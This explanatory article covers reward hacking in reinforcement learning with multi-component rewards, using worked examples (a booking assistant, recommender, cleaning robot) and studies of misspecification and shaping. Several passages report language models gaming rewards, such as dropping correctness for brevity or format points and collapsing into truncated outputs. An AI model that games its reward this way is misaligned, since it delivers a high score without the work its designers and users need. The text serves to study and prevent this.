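# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning with multi-component reward functions

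## What a multi-term reward is and how an agent exploits it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more frequent. In many systems, the reward is the sum of several scores, or terms, such as one for finishing the task, one for the time taken and one for politeness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but the work the designers wanted doesn't improve, or gets worse. A reward with several terms is vulnerable to this because the agent can raise the total through whichever term is easiest to increase.

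### Learning from a score

An agent is a program that acts on an environment, which includes any people it talks to. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action or word. In current systems, this is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it, and it has to learn by experiment which movements have these effects.

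One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. The algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, scores them, and then changes the network's parameters slightly. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, raises the log-probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers it for actions that led to low ones, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the change for one action is

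θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(action | situation)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, α for a small step size, G for the reward that followed the action, and the last factor for the direction in which to move θ to make that action likelier. The estimate is noisy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that similar starting points can lead to very different returns, so any single batch may point somewhat the wrong way.

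Most later algorithms replace G with an advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than expected. Training makes the rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, runs the policy several times on the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the expected score. It subtracts this average from each rollout's score, then usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

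The update depends only on the score, not on the designer's purpose. If an unwanted behaviour scores well, the algorithm reinforces it as readily as the intended one.

The standard historical example is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game in which most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

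Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, interpret the targets as a shaping reward, a reward given on the way to the goal to make learning easier. Such a reward can change which policy is best, and here it did. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem that a bonus of the form F = γφ(s′) − φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Here φ gives every state a value, such as distance along the course, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the factor by which future rewards shrink. With this bonus and γ at 1, the agent gains φ by moving forward and loses the same amount by coming back, so a lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing. Target points differ because the boat keeps them when it turns round.

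### Why designers add terms, and how they add them up

The obvious fix for the boat is to add a second term that rewards progress or finishing. Designers often add extra terms, usually for good reasons. One is that the main reward is sparse. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never earn that reward within the training budget, so the designer also rewards intermediate steps. Another reason is efficiency. A program should run fast as well as pass its tests, and a research agent should not send forty queries where two would do. A third is style, which covers format, length and tone. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, in general, no single signal captures everything one wants.

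*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on a small budget, shows how such a list grows. Verma trained an agent to answer questions with the help of a search tool. A reward based on accuracy alone would give the same score to an agent that searched and read as to one that ignored the tool and guessed equally well from memory, so the reward grew to five terms. The correctness term compared the answer with a reference answer, and the grounding term rewarded answers that the retrieved passages supported. The other three terms were penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Each term addressed a failure that Verma expected or had already met.

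The usual way to combine such terms is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Each r is a reward term, which some papers call a component, a dimension or a channel, and each w is its weight. Penalties enter with a minus sign. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed weights throughout training as common practice. Summing the terms gives the standard algorithms the single number they need, but that number does not show how much each term contributed. With three equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can earn the same reward, and the update then treats them alike.

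### A booking assistant

Consider an assistant that books appointments by telephone, with the reward

R = 1·success − 0.05·turns + 0.5·courtesy

Success is 1 if a booking exists when the call ends and 0 otherwise. Turns is the number of times the assistant speaks. Courtesy is a politeness score between 0 and 1 from an automatic judge. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Behaviour | Success | Turns | Courtesy | Reward |
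|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: books properly | 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| B: books after long pleasantries | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C: politely ends the call at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| D: books curtly | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

A scores highest, with 1 − 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.05. The curt assistant gains 0.10 by using two fewer turns than A but loses 0.30 in courtesy. B gets the full courtesy score but loses a whole point for taking twenty turns.

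The weights work as exchange rates. One booking is worth twenty turns, and perfect courtesy is worth ten. By setting the turn penalty to 0.05 and the courtesy weight to 0.5, the designer has decided, knowingly or not, that an assistant may take up to ten extra turns to go from rude to perfectly courteous.

An algorithm that compares these four rollouts as a group would subtract their average reward, 0.65, from each reward. Before any division by the spread, the advantages would be +0.40 for A, −0.15 for B, −0.45 for C and +0.20 for D. The update would make proper booking more likely, curt booking somewhat more likely, and the other two behaviors less likely, even though B made the booking.

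### Proxy, specification gaming, reward hacking, policy collapse

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. The courtesy score is a proxy for how customers feel about the call. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "politeness inflation" among the typical ways language models exploit surface features of a reward. Success is also a proxy, because a filled slot in the calendar may be the wrong slot.

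A proxy reward that looks reasonable can still lead to bad behavior. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a policy trained to control some of the cars in a traffic simulation. The goal was short commutes, but the policy was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the main road smoothly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the car on the ramp never arrived.

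Detecting this kind of exploit requires a held-out measure, which tracks the intended result but is not part of the training reward. For the booking assistant, this might be the share of callers who turn up to an appointment they asked for.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking, in its narrower and more useful sense, is specification gaming that happens through training, where the training reward rises while the intended result stays flat or falls. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction: a model learns reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but it may also game specifications in deployment, when it is no longer being updated.

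Current usage is looser than this. Wang and colleagues treat specification gaming, reward gaming, reward overoptimization, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it, and the literature uses all of these terms for roughly the same event.

The formal definitions are stricter but differ from one another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Skalse et al. prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The booking assistant's reward fails this condition because an assistant that books after thirty turns of perfect courtesy earns 1 − 1.50 + 0.50 = 0, less than the 0.20 for hanging up. The reward is therefore hackable even though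 A comes first in the table, but whether training ever produces a policy that exploits it is an empirical question. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen baseline policy.

Policy collapse is the narrowing of a policy, during training, to a few useless or repetitive outputs. Researchers often track it by measuring entropy, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines as H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), where the sum runs over the possible outputs y for a prompt x. An assistant that chose among A, B, C and D with equal probability would have an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. One that always chose C would have an entropy of zero, but so would one that always chose A, the output the designer wants, so low entropy alone is weak evidence of collapse.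 *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents for long research tasks, diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling while task reward plateaus. A collapsed research agent may still produce long rollouts full of tool calls while repeating nearly the same search each time.

Collapse can also go unnoticed when scores are good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes mode collapse in which the few remaining outputs each rate highly, so only a measure of variety across outputs would reveal the loss. Collapse and reward hacking can each occur without the other. An assistant could hack its reward by finding many charming ways of not making a booking, and its outputs would still be varied. If it instead repeated one greeting until the caller gave up, while its reward fell, it would have collapsed but would not be hacking its reward.

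### Three faults in a reward

The simplest fault is a missing term. In a Lego-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. Such criteria are easy to overlook because no human would think of violating them. The booking reward also doesn't depend on whether the appointment suits the caller, so an assistant that pushed everyone into the first free slot would lose no reward.

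A term can also be present but too weak. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting, meaning that the proxy and true reward include the same goals but weight them differently. In the Atari game Riverraid, they wanted a plane that stayed in the air and moved smoothly, but set the penalty for jerky movement too low. True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training went on. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and tested them with increasingly large networks. True reward dropped with one of the four misweighted proxies, and with four of the five that measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the system. Nine hand-made cases are too few for a ranking, but a weak term seems less likely to lower true reward than a missing or mistaken one. How weak a term can be before it causes problems depends on the other weights in the sum.

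The fault most specific to multi-term rewards is a term that the agent can earn without achieving the goal. Behaviour C collects 0.25 for courtesy without booking anything. This does no harm in the table, because A earns far more, but the assistant first has to learn A. Suppose that early in training it completes only a fraction p of the bookings it attempts, and that an honest attempt takes six turns at courtesy 0.7 whether it succeeds or not. An attempt then earns p + 0.05 on average, while a polite goodbye earns 0.20, so the assistant earns more by saying goodbye as long as it succeeds less than 15 per cent of the time.

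Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that give equal credit to each term. In the most extreme case, no output can satisfy both terms. Pursuing the side term always earns a reward of 1, while pursuing the main term succeeds with probability ρ and so earns ρ on average. If ρ is below 1, an idealised GRPO moves to the side behaviour from any starting point. This can happen even when both terms are measured accurately. In one of their examples, a small language model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (word fragments). After training on correctness plus a bonus for brevity, it answered 1 in eight tokens, with no working.

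The same thing happened when Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted reward terms for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the combined format and length reward rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Recovery is then hard because once short, well-formatted, wrong answers fill the batch, the algorithm has few correct ones to compare them with, and the accuracy term has little left to reinforce.

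Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on both the model and the reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent during training, while its format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4. This is reward hacking even by the base-policy standard of *Correlated Proxies*. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, trained on the same summed reward, improved in accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. It had much less accuracy to lose, which probably explains part of the difference.

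Verma's search agent failed in a similar way to the Qwen model. At step 500 it gave the exact reference answer to about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and the grounding measure looked excellent, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs. Verma first suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416. This is one practitioner's run, without a controlled comparison, but the diagnosis fits the arithmetic. In a plain sum, every term adds reward whether or not the answer is right, so new weights only change which easy points are worth collecting. Verma kept the five terms but added a gate, so that the four besides correctness count only to the extent that the answer is correct.

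## Choosing the terms: what happens when one is left out

Verma's gate controls how much the secondary terms count, but it has no effect on anything the reward leaves out. Designers always leave something out, because some of what they want is hard to measure and some of it never occurs to them. This is often harmless, but it causes problems when the agent can earn more reward by sacrificing what was left out. There are fairly exact results on when that happens.

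### Why optimisation drains whatever the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants several things and a robot whose instructions cover only some of them. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for resources under a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and it changes the world step by step to maximize that proxy.

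If this process settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. This would increase the proxy while still satisfying the constraint, so the state would not be final. The result holds however much the person values the unnamed attribute, because the proxy does not include it.

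Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its operator's utility is the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are made up, and the rest follows from the formulas.

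| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As a robot passes through these states in order, the proxy keeps rising, while utility climbs to 20 and then drops well below its starting value. An operator who looked only at the first half of the run would conclude that the proxy worked. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility also rose at first and then fell, and it ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

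Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, as they point out. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation must eventually push utility below any level one cares to name. One condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, for every level of utility.) The other is that the floor of some unnamed attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

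(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and a few technical assumptions hold, the loss is certain.

These conditions can fail in several ways. The omitted attributes may have a high floor. If something outside the reward kept diversity and well-being from dropping below 4, maximizing the proxy in the example would put revenue and engagement at 5.83 each, for a utility of 19.7, which is better than the start. Returns may also be constant. With U = x + y and the limit x + y ≤ 10, moving everything from y to x leaves utility at 10, so omitting y does no harm. If the attributes do not compete, lowering one frees no resources for the other, and the swap gains nothing. The recommender example does not fit the conditions perfectly either. Its limit is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity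 below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, and utility falls no lower than 14.1. Utility can fall without limit only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources.

Competition is common in practice, though. In the booking assistant's calls, the shared resource is time, because checking that a slot suits the caller takes extra turns.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unnamed attribute at its current value, so that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But in the recommender, with diversity and well-being fixed at 6.4, revenue and engagement could rise only from 3 to about 3.01, because the starting state already uses almost all the attention available. The remedy is also hard to build, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, since the robot has to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed.

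In the other remedy, the person checks the state at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the robot might wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny increase in a named one, so the best the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers unnamed attributes only to spend the freed resources on named ones. If the person then names the J most sensitive attributes, small steps will raise utility.

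In the recommender, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start these are revenue and engagement, at 0.17 each against 0.08 for the other two. The operator's proxy was right at first but stopped being right when all four attributes reached 5, which is when the operator should have intervened. The guarantee depends on the robot not moving too far between checks.

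Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the person repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the others still, the process converges on the best possible state. This result depends on the assumptions behind both remedies. Someone also still has to notice that diversity is becoming scarce, even if no one can score it at every step.

### Unhackable pairs of rewards

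The recommender's loss depends on competition and diminishing returns. Skalse and colleagues ask a question that needs neither: can a simplified reward be safe whatever path training takes? In symbols, a pair of rewards is unhackable if no two policies π and π′ give

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. Ties are allowed, so a simplified reward may treat two policies as equal where the true reward separates them.

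Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward omits the kitchen, the true reward and this proxy are unhackable as long as the robot either cleans or skips each room. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second result. Giving the rooms equal weight can also fail. If their true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, a reward of 1 per room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the first is worth 2.5 and the second 3.

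Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that a reward can omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it keeps. This condition is too weak when the kept terms differ in value. Suppose the attic is worth 2, the bedroom 3 and the omitted kitchen 1.5. The reward then ranks the bedroom alone, at 3, above the attic plus kitchen, at 2, although their true values are 3 and 3.5. A term is safe to drop only if it is too small to overturn any comparison between combinations of the remaining terms.

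Even the safe cases become hackable if the robot can act randomly. In the earlier example, three rooms are worth 1 each to the owner and the reward omits only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the reward and 1 for the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the reward and 1.9 for the owner. The pair of reward functions is now hackable because switching from the second robot to the first raises the reward but leaves the owner worse off.

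In general, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically if neither is constant. Suppose a weighted coin, tossed at the start of each rollout, chooses between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Under either reward, some weighting of the coin matches the score of any other policy π. If the two rewards required different weightings, one halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which unhackability rules out. The weightings must therefore agree for every π, and the weighting that matches a policy determines its rank under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues extend this to ordinary policies, which choose afresh at each step, using the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

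Over all stochastic policies, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if one is constant or both rank the policies the same way. This remains true if we consider only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But if the set of policies is finite, every reward can form a useful unhackable pair with some other reward. Language models choose words by probability, so their policies are stochastic and the first result applies to them.

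Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policies that make it so. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't learn to solve climate change, but the existence of a policy that did so would be enough to make its reward hackable. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a designer can safely drop a term, but it doesn't show how likely hacking is.

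### Three kinds of misspecification, tested

Pan and colleagues tried to measure how often faulty rewards cause trouble. Besides the traffic simulator and Riverraid, they used a simulated epidemic, in which the policy chose each day whether to raise, lower or keep the restrictions, which had five levels, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needed a dose of insulin every five minutes. They sorted their proxies into misweightings, ontological errors and scope errors. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a scope error, the proxy covers too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitored speed only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

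Pan and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for a missing term. They classed the epidemic proxy, which counted public health and the economy but omitted political cost, as an ontological error. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before intensive-care beds had begun to fill. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, so the larger networks' policy was better on the two measured terms. It was worse only on the assumption that restrictions without a visible emergency provoke unrest, and a reader who doubts that assumption could call it an improvement.

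The diabetes case is easier to judge. The proxy was health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not afford the safest treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose.

The most influential finding was that behaviour can change suddenly as networks grow. Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by factors of between a hundred and ten thousand. With four of the nine proxies, they found a size at which the proxy score jumped, the true reward dropped and the behaviour changed in kind. The car that stopped on the ramp was one of these cases, and results from smaller networks would not have predicted it. The tally is based mainly on network size, so the misweighted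 Riverraid proxy counts as harmless even though longer training lowered its true reward.

Checking beforehand whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have given little warning of hacking. The correlation across 30 rollouts was positive in most cases where hacking occurred, and it remained high after training. It was negative only in the merging task where speed replaced commuting time. The later definition in *Correlated Proxies* accounts for this by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy.

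These experiments date from 2022, and the networks were tiny by current standards. In the merging task, the network that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy had one hidden layer of four units. Their prediction that larger models would exploit faulty rewards more is now a common explanation for reward hacking in language models. Wang and colleagues include it in their "proxy compression hypothesis". They propose that training compresses many human criteria into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same reward, and stronger optimisation then leads the model to produce whichever is easier. The hypothesis is a good way to organise many cases, but it is a framework that has not been decisively tested. Reward hacking can clearly develop without an increase in model size, since accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs collapsed during the training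 of a single model.

Later work on the same benchmark is more encouraging about repairing a faulty reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the faulty proxy and adds a correction learned from comparisons between pairs of rollouts. This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The paper argues that a badly wrong reward may need correcting on only a few transitions, and that most known cases involve rewarding something too much rather than too little. The comparisons came from simulated judges, so it is uncertain how much the method would reduce the number needed from real people.

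### When a helper term is harmless

Excess reward often comes from a term that the designer added to make learning easier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles because, like the racing boat, it lost no reward for turning round.

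Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that are not of the form F = γφ(s′) − φ(s). The value φ(s) is called the potential of state s. To see why this form is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a rollout that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) + ...

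The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and φ is bounded, the first part approaches zero as the rollout continues. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

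Individual shaping rewards can still look exploitable. Let φ be minus the distance to the goal and γ be 0.99. A bicycle standing still 100 metres away receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step, which seems to be a reward for doing nothing. Discounted over an endless rollout, these rewards add up to 100, the same total that a bicycle riding straight to the goal receives. A designer who added them up without the discount would find a loophole that does not exist in training. If rollouts can end, the potential has to be zero in every state where they can stop, or else the leftover γᵀφ(s_T) will reward some endings more than others.

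Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to understand the result. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward that follows each action. Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as initializing the Q-values from the potential. The bonus works as an initial guess that experience corrects.

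*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse. Apart from rescaling, any change to the reward that is not a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A bonus for courtesy or for staying in lane is rarely a difference of potentials, so the guarantee does not cover it, and even a small bonus can change which policy is optimal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long spell in an ordinary state that gives no reward. The faulty reward adds M/20 at an intermediate goal, where the agent can stay. If a full cycle through the final goal took 100 steps, the agent would average about M/100 per step, and it would get five times as much by never leaving the intermediate goal.

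Designers seldom use the safe form of shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents and found shaping in at least 13. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true reward or an argument that the shaping was safe.

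### Checking degenerate behaviours by hand

Simple arithmetic can reveal several of these faults before any training. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Staying parked is clearly better, but of the nine rewards they studied that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

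It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose a complete trip earns 100 for progress and a crash costs 20. The car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30, and the parked car gets 0. Raising the penalty to 60 brings the crash down to −10, so the reward now passes the test. But passing says little about how much risk the reward tolerates. To find out, solve for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

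100p − 10(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 1/11. A car that crashed on ten trips out of eleven would do as well as one that stayed parked, and a slightly safer car would do better. The penalty would have to be 99,950 for the break-even point to be one crash in a thousand trips.

Knox and colleagues ran this second test on the nine rewards, and none required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Under even the strictest reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that estimate and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where that standard is not appropriate.

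A common objection is that a very large crash penalty teaches the agent to stay parked, because early in training it crashes so often that not driving is the better choice. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They propose starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final weights should express what the designer wants, and the early ones are a temporary aid.

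A check of this kind can follow four steps for any reward with several terms:

1. List the outcomes that matter, including those with no term. For driving, Knox and colleagues name progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. For each outcome, imagine two rollouts that differ in nothing else. If they earn the same total, the reward has no term for that outcome. Look for double counting too. A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for the same dent.
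2. For each term, find the cheapest way to earn it without doing the task. Add doing nothing, stopping at once, and repeating any step that pays.
3. Work out the total reward for each of these behaviours, using the weights and the discount that training will use. Do the same for the intended behaviour, once assuming that it succeeds and once at the success rate an untrained agent could manage.
4. If any degenerate behaviour scores as high as the intended one, change the reward and go through the whole list again, since a new term brings new ways of earning it.

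The calculation is more useful before tuning than after. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved well. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used in the trials. The final run is usually longer, and an agent that looks fine in a short trial, as Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agent would have, may misbehave when trained for longer.

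The test is limited to behaviours people think of, and a designer who rewards average speed may never imagine a car parked on the ramp. Knox and colleagues suggest a version of the test for behaviour that turns up during training. The designer alters the bad rollout just enough to remove the fault, then scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function favours the fault, and the designer adds the pair of rollouts to the list for the next check.

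## Combining the terms: sums, gates and constraints

Once the terms pass these checks, the designer has to combine them into a single number. A weighted sum adds them up. A gate multiplies the secondary terms by a measure of how far the agent met the main goal. A constraint sets a level for a term, and training adjusts that term's weight to keep the term at that level. The same terms can favour quite different behaviour depending on which method the designer uses.

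### How far a weight can move

If the success weight in the booking assistant's reward is an unknown w instead of 1, and the turn penalty stays at 0.05 and the courtesy weight at 0.5, the assistant that books properly (A) earns w + 0.05. The one that politely ends the call at once (C) still earns 0.20, so ending the call earns more than booking properly when w is below 0.15. The other two behaviours that make a booking don't change this threshold, because they earn less than A at every value of w.

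The other weights have thresholds too. The table below varies one weight at a time and leaves the other two at their original values.

| Weight | A wins if the weight is | Below that range | Above that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | above 0.15 | C, ends the call | A still wins |
| Turn penalty | 0.011 to 0.15 | B, long pleasantries | D, books curtly |
| Courtesy | 0.17 to 2.33 | D, books curtly | B, long pleasantries |

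The ranges are wide, which is reassuring, but they cover only four behaviours. A fifth that nobody listed could narrow any of them.

They also assume that an attempt at booking always succeeds. If an attempt succeeds only with probability p, attempting beats ending the call when pw is above 0.15. The assistant therefore needs a success rate above 15 per cent at w = 1, but only above 3 per cent at w = 5.

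A very large success weight may fix the problem, but with small batches the assistant will then learn courtesy slowly, if at all. At w = 5, A still earns 0.20 more than D, the curt assistant, but a failed call earns 5 less than a successful one. In a small batch, chance variation in which calls succeed will swamp the difference between a polite booking and a curt one.

### Behaviour that no weights select

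Some policies never earn the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies have average scores on two terms of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With nonnegative weights w1 and w2, not both zero, the policies earn w1, w2 and 0.45(w1 + w2). The larger of w1 and w2 is at least half their sum, so one of the two extreme policies always earns at least 0.5(w1 + w2), which is more than the balanced policy earns.

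If two policies each score 1 on one term and 0 on the other, a balanced policy that scores 0.55 on both has the highest weighted sum whenever the first weight makes up between 45 and 55 per cent of the total. If the balanced policy scores only 0.45 on both, it never has the highest sum. On a graph with one axis for each term, it then lies below the straight line that joins the other two policies, and a weighted sum can pick out only points on or beyond that line. A designer who tuned the weights by watching the agent would see it jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that the algorithm was unstable.

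If only averages matter, the designer loses nothing, because a policy that flips a fair coin before each rollout and then follows one extreme or the other averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both terms. But no individual caller gets that average. If the terms are success and courtesy, the assistant makes the booking but is rude to half its callers, and it politely refuses the other half.

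A designer who wants every call to go reasonably well has to apply a rule within each rollout, such as multiplying the scores. If the balanced policy scores 0.45 on both terms in every rollout, it earns 0.2025 each time, while the two extreme policies, and any mixture of them, earn zero.

### Putting the secondary terms behind a gate

A gate uses multiplication but puts one term in charge. For the booking assistant, the gated reward is

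R = success + success · (0.5·courtesy − 0.05·turns)

The three behaviours that make a booking keep their old totals, while the total for ending the call drops from 0.20 to 0. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p now earns 1.05p on average. This beats ending the call whenever p is above zero, so the 15 per cent threshold disappears.

The reward function for Verma's search agent changed from a sum to a gate in this way. Its correctness term was an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A grounding term compared the answer's words with the retrieved passages, and three penalties discouraged wasteful or malformed tool calls. The function received only the transcript and the reference answer from the training software, so it had to reconstruct the agent's searches from the transcript.

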